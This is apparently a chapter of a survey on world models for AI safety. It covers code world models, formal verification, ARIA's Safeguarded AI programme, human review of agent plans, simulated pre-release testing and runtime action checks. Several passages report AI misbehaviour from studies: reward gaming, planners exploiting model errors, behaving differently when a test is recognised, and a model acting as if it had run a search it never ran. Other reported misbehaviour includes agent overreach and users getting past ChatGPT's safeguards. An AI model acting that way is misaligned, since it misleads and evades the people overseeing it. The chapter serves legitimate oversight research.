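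In 2024, two systems used search to write world models in general-purpose code. WorldCoder keeps many drafts and repeatedly chooses one for the language model to improve. According to *Agentic World Modeling*, it needs little experience and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code. Dainese and colleagues' *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search to guide a language model as it edits a program that defines the environment. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the search keeps the versions that best fit recorded transitions.

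Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report the most detailed results in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary language and recordings of five games between players who moved at random. Gemini wrote a program that listed the legal moves, applied them and gave out rewards. Each recorded transition became a set of tests, and Gemini repaired the program until it passed them all or Gemini reached its limit on calls. A conventional tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

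Lehrach and colleagues tested their method on ten games, including four that they invented so that Gemini could not have seen the code. In the five games without hidden information, among them Connect Four, backgammon and a new variant of chess, Gemini wrote a correct program every time. Agents that searched with these programs played about as well as agents that searched with the real game code, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when it chose its own moves. The method beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

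*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage in Connect Four, where the agent with a program won 29 games and lost one against the language model that wrote the program. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. Other work from 2026 extends the method beyond board games. *PatchWorld* (2026) builds executable world models for the environments of software agents, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes AutoWebWorld, which represents a website as a finite list of states with fixed rules for moving between them.

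### Hidden cards, chance and pixels

A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so even a program with perfect rules isn't enough to work out the current state of the game. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a second program that takes one player's observations and guesses the complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. They tested each guess by running it through the game program and checking that it reproduced those observations.

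They did this under two conditions. In "open deck" training, the recordings included the hidden cards. In "closed deck" training, they included only what one player saw and did. The table gives results on new games, in per cent, for four of the five games with hidden information:

| Game | Rules correct (open deck) | Guesses consistent (open deck) | Guesses consistent (closed deck) | Calls to Gemini (open deck) |
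|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8 | 100 | 97.1 | 4 |
| Quadranto | 100 | 98.6 | 95.2 | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3 | 100 | 67.4 | 23 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6 | 53.8 | 9.5 | 500 |

The gin rummy program failed even with the cards visible, although the paper's text gives a slightly better figure of 79% for the game's rules. Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. The bargaining program passed every test during training but still got 1.7% of new transitions wrong.

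A closed-deck program can also explain everything the player sees with a hidden state that isn't the real one. In Hand of war, one of the invented games, the closed-deck agent played better than the open-deck agent, perhaps because Gemini was free to make up a simpler state. A made-up state is fine for winning games, but it is a problem for oversight because an inspector would be reading a clear description of a hidden state that the game doesn't have.

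Chance causes a related difficulty. Lehrach and colleagues treat chance as an extra player who picks the dice rolls and card draws, so all other rules can be deterministic. In Pong, this player would decide at each step whether the game repeats the previous action. As with language world models, tests on single transitions can't show whether the program gives each outcome the right probability.

Raw images are harder still. The Pong rules above refer to `ball.column`, but a camera or a screen supplies only pixels. Another program, usually a neural network, has to find the ball first, and if it confuses the ball with a digit of the score, the rules will predict the motion of the wrong object. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with visual interfaces to future work. *Code World Model* (2026) goes in the opposite direction, from code to images. A coding agent keeps the state and rules of a virtual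 world in a program, and a learned video model draws the pictures. This works when the program defines what exists, but a robot in a real street has to recover the state from the pictures.

### What a checking program can prove

With three actions per step, Pong has about 3.5 billion action sequences of 20 steps, too many to inspect as separate rollouts. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, avoids this by examining each state only once, even if many sequences lead to it. For example, if the paddle has 50 possible positions, the checker can determine whether the paddle can ever leave the screen by examining only 50 × 3 = 150 combinations of position and action, however long the game lasts. If none of them takes the paddle off the screen, this proves that it stays on the screen under every policy, including policies nobody has trained yet.

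If a model includes chance, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of reaching a bad state. With or without chance, the environment has to be small or regular enough for the checker to cover, and the checker needs an exact definition of "bad".

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems in general. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their proposal needs three things:

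- A world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, covering every effect that matters for safety.
- A safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier that produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Writing M for the world model and δ for the accepted risk, the verifier has to show that

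P(the system violates the specification, according to M) ≤ δ

The system itself can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or each of its outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of supplying each component. For world models, a trained black-box simulator such as DreamerV3's would be at level 1 of 5. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. For verifiers, only the top three of eleven levels are strong enough, and the lowest of those three consists of methods that show how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked.

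Dalrymple and colleagues argue for using a world model, rather than proving something about the policy directly, because a model can be much simpler than a policy. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is very complicated. They concede that which of the two is easier to make readable will vary by domain.

The specification may be the hardest part outside narrow tasks. "The paddle stays on the screen" is easy to formalise, and engineers already write specifications for collision avoidance. Formalising "Never give harmful advice" would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. A measurable stand-in for harm may also stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

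### When the model is wrong

A proof about a model guarantees nothing in situations where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors in sensing, memory or carrying out an action can also lead to unsafe decisions.

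Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply is that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this gives 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Reaching 99.9% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million.

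The formula is correct, but using it requires an estimate of ε. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million, an engineer would need about three million error-free test steps, drawn from the same kinds of situations the agent will meet. If the agent exploits errors in its model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player did, an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour could be far too low.

A model can also handle ignorance by allowing a range of behaviours instead of predicting a single one. For example, a delivery robot's model can assume that a pedestrian moves at no more than 3 metres per second, and so could be anywhere within 6 metres of their current position after two seconds. If that assumption holds, a plan that is safe for every point in that circle is safe whatever the pedestrian does. On a crowded pavement, though, the circles cover everything, and standing still may be the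 only plan that can be proved safe.

Much of the dispute is about whether models can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, noting that the function of much human RNA is unknown. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, asks how anyone could write a model that covers every way an AI system might exploit human psychology.

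The objection is weaker for narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking orders against a fixed list of sequences requires little biology, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a lot.

The proponents also have two general replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator or a critic can challenge them. That is a real advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be wrong. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way that things could go wrong.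 The system's knowledge might also stay in its weights, where no verifier can use it.

Some critics attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies to the charge that supporters promise a failure rate of zero by saying that the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple backup controller when they disagree. The monitor is needed because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which answers a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The monitor may still react too late, because the first sign of a wrong model could be the accident it was meant to prevent.

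### Checking the model while it is still learning

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes making verification part of learning, so that an agent always has an estimate of how far to trust its own model. The example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must never collide with workers or other robots. When it finds a corridor blocked, it would go through a loop:

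1. A language model revises the task's formal specification in the light of what the robot has seen.
2. The language model writes a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, to serve as the world model.
3. A model checker tests the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model repairs the program, and the robot uses it to plan or to train a policy.
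5. The robot carries out part of the task, collects new observations and starts again.

Delgrange also wants each part of the model to have a measure of its reliability. Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were using it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. One way is to keep every model that fits the data so far. If one model gives a 0.1% chance of a collision and another gives 4%, and the limit is 1%, the robot stays out of the shortcut.

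This research agenda addresses the central objection more directly than a fixed proof does, but it has no experiments yet. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error often assume that the data stay the same, which stops being true as soon as the policy changes. The generated programs may contradict one another, and repeated verification could be slow. The robot also has to detect that the shortcut is unfamiliar, and it may fail to do so if its latent state leaves out whatever distinguishes a forklift route from an empty corridor.

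### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents.

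In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA announced that it had dropped the programme's plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped the second phase of the programme's demonstrations in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

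Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a rolling call for proposals in that area. Some of the original theory projects continue, including one at the University of Bristol on a mathematical form for world models.

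Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because the system being modelled is itself a program with exact rules. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a piloted helicopter. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

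This is strong evidence that AI can supply the verifier, at least for software, but much weaker evidence that anyone can supply an adequate model of a street, a patient or an economy. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people's trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

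## Does seeing the predicted future help a person oversee an agent?

A person who can't follow a formal proof may still be able to watch a short video and recognise an accident. If an agent has a world model and a decoder, an overseer can review its plan before the agent carries it out:

1. The agent chooses a sequence of actions, and the world model rolls it out.
2. The decoder turns the predicted latent states into pictures.
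3. A person approves the plan, rejects it or corrects it.
4. After an approval the agent acts, and after a correction it makes a new plan and shows that one too.

Suppose a delivery robot's rollout shows it crossing a hall at full speed, and the person watching knows that someone has just mopped the floor. The person could tell the robot to slow down, which would correct this plan. If the world model accepts language, they could instead tell it that the floor is slippery, which would also change the predictions behind every later plan.

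### Correcting the world model in words

In *Language-Guided World Models*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a world model that accepts such descriptions for Messenger, a game on a 10-by-10 grid. The player must fetch a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Three characters, such as a mage, a plane and a dog, serve as the message, goal and enemy, and each chases the player, flees or stays still. The player earns 0.5 points for fetching the message and 1 point for delivering it. Touching the enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, deducts 1 point and ends the game.

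The characters' roles change from game to game, so the player needs the manual, which has one sentence for each character, such as "The plane fleeing from you has the classified report." The world model takes the manual and the history of the game as input. To predict what a character will do, the model finds the sentence that mentions that character and uses the words about its role and movement. It has to learn what these words mean from about 100,000 recorded games. For example, it has to learn that "jet" and "airliner" are also names for the plane.

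Zhang and colleagues tested the model on new games at three levels of difficulty:

- Easy: the three characters never appeared together in training, but each has a familiar role and movement.
- Medium: the three did appear together, but each now has a new role, a new movement or both.
- Hard: the three never appeared together, and each has a new role, a new movement or both.

Without the manual, a world model can only predict that characters will behave as they did in training. In one hard game, such a model predicted that touching a whale would end the game, but the whale was carrying the message. Across the hard games, 15% of the point gains and losses predicted by the model without the manual were correct, compared with 70% for the model with the manual.

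The researchers then simulated a plan review. Each agent started with an untrained policy and had to prepare for a new game without playing it. It made plans inside its world model, and an expert named the best action for each situation in the plan. For some agents, the world model also received the manual, which stood in for a person's corrections. All the agents then played the real game, with these average scores over 30 games per level:

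| Level | World model without language | World model with the manual | World model given a perfect reading of the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Medium | −0.41 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Hard | −0.21 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

In the hardest setting, language raised the agent's average score by 0.83 points, in a game with a maximum score of 1.5. The paper's introduction describes this as an average reward three to four times higher, but the table doesn't support a ratio because the agent without language lost points on average. Language also helped when the expert replaced the agent's plans with its own, although the gain in hard games fell to 0.46 points when that expert was a mediocre player.

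Programs rather than people played the expert in this exchange, and the agent received the whole manual once, before making any plans. The experiment therefore shows that a correct and complete description can repair a world model's predictions. It didn't test whether a person would notice the mistake in a rendered plan, describe it in words the model can use, and do both quickly enough to be worth the effort. It also didn't test what happens when the person's correction is wrong.

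### Showing what would have had to be different

A reviewer may also want to know why an agent didn't do what they expected. An ordinary world model can show what the expected action would have led to, but not what would have made the agent choose it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3. Trained on the agent's own recordings played backwards, it predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it.

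Suppose a delivery robot stops at a half-closed door that its owner expected it to go through. The forward model predicts the state after the robot has gone through. From that, the reverse model predicts a state that would normally come before it, which the decoder might draw as the same corridor with the door wide open. The owner can then open the door instead of retraining the robot. But the reverse model has only learned which states usually came before an action, so the robot's policy might not choose to go through even when the door is open.

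Singh and colleagues tested these pictures on 70 adults recruited online. The participants watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple 2D game. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings. All participants also received four snapshots from the video, and for 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse world model. Everyone had to identify the object involved and what had happened to it, from 16 possible combinations. The game's recipes used ingredients such as lava so that common sense wouldn't give away the answer.

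| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Participants who saw the pictures also reported a lower workload and took about as long as the others, roughly 3.6 minutes per scenario. These results are good evidence that a world model's pictures can help people without technical training diagnose a failure.

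Preventing a failure is harder than diagnosing one. The participants knew that something had gone wrong, and the researchers had already found the moment when the agent left the right path and included it among the four snapshots. The agents were also unusually easy to diagnose because Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each one in a single layout, so any change to the layout could confuse it. The study did not test whether participants could use what they had learned to get the agent to make the coffee.

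The pictures also raised participants' trust in the system. The agents were the same in both groups and failed in every scenario, so greater trust was not clearly an improvement.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

People can also judge imagined behaviour before an agent has any plan to review. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that uses a world model to generate short sequences of behaviour for people to label. The labels train a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate a situation, and the agent then uses the predicted ratings to plan.

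Random sequences would waste the person's time, because most of them show nothing interesting. ReQueST instead searches for the sequence, τ, that maximises

J(τ) + λ ln p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives to the sequence, and λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. J measures how useful a label is likely to be, and the method uses four versions of it:

- Uncertainty is high where several reward models disagree about the rating.
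- High predicted reward brings up behaviour that the reward model may be overrating, so that a person can correct it before an agent learns to exploit the error.
- Low predicted reward brings up situations that the reward model considers unsafe, which would otherwise be rare in the data.
- Novelty favours sequences unlike those that already have labels.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The predicted reward is the average of the rewards for these labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If "good" is worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −1, a situation with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a predicted reward of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6.

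Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a task in which an agent moves across a square to a goal and has to avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training, but in the test it started close to the trap and had to go around it. Methods that used labels only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST had generated hypothetical positions inside the trap and had them labelled, so its reward model recognised every unsafe position and its agent never entered one. However, the labels came from programs that were always correct, not from people.

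The best value of λ depended on the task. Finding the trap required positions that the agent couldn't have reached in training, so ReQueST had to give realism little weight. In a car-racing game, it worked best when every sequence followed the world model exactly. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic images hard to interpret and label.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. The agent had a first-person view of a 3D arena and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring while trying to stay safe, and the world model was trained on recordings of their exploration. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching 700 clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve for each to rate how good every moment was.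 The curve was meant to rise as the agent approached an apple and go below zero near the edge.

A standard model-free agent learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times in training. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors making the recordings. The resulting agent made very few safety errors, but it collected only two apples on average. Removing every recording that contained a fall from the world model's data made no significant difference to the agent's safety, so the agent had learned about this danger from people's judgements.

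In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks controlled the standard agent's reward signal. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Contractors gave low ratings to clips in which the agent came close to a block. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

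Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method needs people who can recognise danger, preferably early enough to prevent harm. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor may drop it without warning, and a future AI system might tamper with its reward in a way that people can't recognise. In principle, they could have checked the finished agent by watching it inside the world model, but the model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough.

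### How carefully do people review plans?

The 2026 measurements below come from people reading written plans, requests and logs, not looking at pictures from a world model. They still matter because they show how people behave when their job is to approve an agent's actions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests were unsafe, often because of something the agent had done earlier. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoices into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the report. Each participant used one of four displays:

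| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

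The last display most resembles a rollout, because it describes in writing an outcome that the reviewer would otherwise have to work out. It did best, but its advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated difference was 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

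The researchers also made sure that every consequence stated to these reviewers was correct. In a separate test, the program that generates the statements missed about 11% of violations. A world model that fails to predict a collision would cause the same problem, since the reviewer would see a safe trip.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on the permission system they used.

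Software developers now regularly review written plans, because coding agents can propose a plan before changing any code. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about this for *Waypoint*. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some accepted a plan because they could inspect or undo the result later, which is reasonable for code in a test branch but not when a robot is about to hit someone.

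Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that displays an agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts of a plan. Sixteen developers used it for one task and an ordinary planning mode for another. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with the tool and 8.2 without. Developers made more requests with the tool, including 15 corrections to what the software should do, compared with 7 such corrections in the ordinary mode. But in 7 of the 32 sessions, counting both modes, the developer asked for no changes and raised no questions.

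After using the tool, the developers were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The study can't show whether the extra review prevented mistakes, because all 32 resulting programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents wrote without any plan.

### When a display makes people too confident

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A clearer display can make this worse if it raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the last of its three studies, each with 12 participants, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy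 was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

In an earlier study in the same series, which compared three designs, people found errors least often when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. World models could mislead people in the same way, because a rollout also shows a process, and every step can look reasonable even if one important fact is wrong.

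People may review an agent's work actively and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially.

Pictures could make over-reliance worse than text does, although none of these studies measures that. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, the world model generated red blocks in arbitrary places if the real ones were out of view at the start. A person watching the clip would have no way to tell these from blocks that had been in view.

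Model exploitation adds to the problem. If a world model of Pong sometimes lets the ball bounce off empty space, the planner may choose a plan that depends on such a bounce, and the reviewer then sees the agent win the point in the predicted future. Such faults were easy to miss in Lu and colleagues' Pong models as long as each agent's own policy was playing.

One possible remedy is to make reviewers question the plan before they can accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced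 over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort, though participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

A world model is well suited to answering "what if" questions because it can roll out the altered plan. Ghosh and colleagues' participants had to imagine the answer themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simulated answer would work better. It does suggest that a display should include the assumptions behind a rollout as well as the rollout itself. For the delivery robot, one assumption might be that the pedestrian at the kerb will stay there.

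### How many plans can one person check?

Rahtz and colleagues' agent made a new plan every 50 steps, up to 18 times in an episode of about 15 seconds. If a person needed 33 seconds to approve each plan, as with Hossain and colleagues' best display, the episode could take about ten minutes. Approving every plan is impractical for an agent that has to react quickly. It makes more sense for slow and costly decisions, such as a large purchase.

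Even then, oversight is difficult when dangerous plans are rare. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 plans, ten of which would cause an accident, and the world model's pictures show the accident in eight of those ten. If the reviewer makes mistakes at the same rates as people using the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, they will approve about two of the eight. They will probably also approve the other two, which look harmless, so about four of the ten dangerous plans will go ahead. They will also wrongly reject about 140 harmless plans, and the review will take more than nine hours. The real figures could be worse, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see a dangerous plan may pay less attention.

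An approval button alone is thus weak evidence of oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly argues that having a takeover button available doesn't prove that a person has effective control.

ReQueST uses people's time more efficiently, because ten hours of judgements trained a reward model that could score any number of plans. But the reward model may be wrong about a situation nobody labelled, and no person is watching when the agent meets it. As a compromise, a program could check every rollout and send only the doubtful ones to a person, who would have time to look at them properly.

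## Can a world model test agents before release and stop unsafe actions?

A program can check far more rollouts than a person can. Before release, engineers can run an agent inside a learned simulator, where its failures harm nobody. After release, a program can predict the result of each action the agent proposes and stop the dangerous ones. Both uses need a world model that is accurate in rare and dangerous situations, which its training data seldom contain.

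### Imitation tools for language agents

A language model can simulate the software that an agent works with. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), an agent that decides to delete records or transfer money gets a plausible reply, but no real records or money are involved. Human reviewers examined the failures found this way and judged that 68.8% would also be failures with real tools. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of testing before an agent gets any real access, in two separate sandboxes. One tests whether the agent attempts unsafe actions by itself, and the other tests whether someone can induce it to get around its restrictions.

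Some recent tests simulate every tool. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the tools only update a record in memory and never contact a real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones on 50 recorded sessions with the office application Lark, half of them failures. A simulator based on the tools' past behavior reproduced the server's detailed replies, while one based only on the documentation gave generic error messages. This difference matters for safety tests because agents often misbehave after an unexpected error. Long sessions are harder to simulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests simulators, cites evidence that their accuracy falls as linked changes accumulate.

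The largest comparison with real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

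Most of these conversations needed little simulation because the user's messages already existed. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

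They therefore tried to make simulated tools more realistic, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with a coding agent. GPT-5.4 imitated the tools' replies with four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A second program, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, where guessing would give 50%.

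This shows that GPT-5.4 found the simulation convincing, but not that the simulation was correct. According to the review *Towards Safe World Models*, a simulator provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions that system will meet. GPT-5.4 both produced the simulation and judged it, so it could have missed its own mistakes. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 was also the agent, its rates of misbehaviour in the simulator were similar to those in real use.

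Realism also helps because a language model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Simulated tests are likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

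### Robots in generated video

A robot's simulator has to generate what its cameras would see. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to take in a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The robot has two arms and four cameras, so the model generates four matching views. A policy uses the generated images to choose the robot's movements, as it would use real ones. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks success or failure.

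The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, and checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the robot really achieved. To measure the ranking, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

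Here n is the number of policies and R is a real success rate. Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality, and the simulator predicts 50%, 52% and 20%. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.1, so the violation is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.07. A simulator that halved every success rate would score a perfect 0, because it would keep the policies in the right order. An engineer could use it to choose between policies, but not to decide whether the best one was safe enough to release.

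The team also changed the scenes with an image editor, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce success the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it is based on only four kinds of change. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it reached for a familiar banana.

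Finally, the team searched for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team set up these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards. It doesn't show how many the simulator misses, because the team didn't report how often dangerous behaviour in reality had also appeared in simulation. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, especially when the gripper was touching something small.

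The most ambitious simulator of this kind is for driving. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar (laser measurements of distance). Engineers can control it by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing a change, such as snow, in words. They can replay a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also simulate events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

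Waymo's announcement gives no figure for how closely simulated drives match real ones. Engineers could measure this for ordinary traffic by comparing simulated drives with recorded ones, but they have no recorded drive to compare with the elephant scene. The model may also have learned more from general video about how an elephant looks than about how it reacts to a car.

### Checking actions as the agent works

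Most runtime checks follow the same steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A world model predicts what the action will lead to.
3. A checking program compares the prediction with a set of rules or a limit on harm.
4. The program allows the action, replaces it with a safer one, or returns it to the agent with a reason.

Unlike a proof that covers every state of a model, such a check covers only the futures it predicts.

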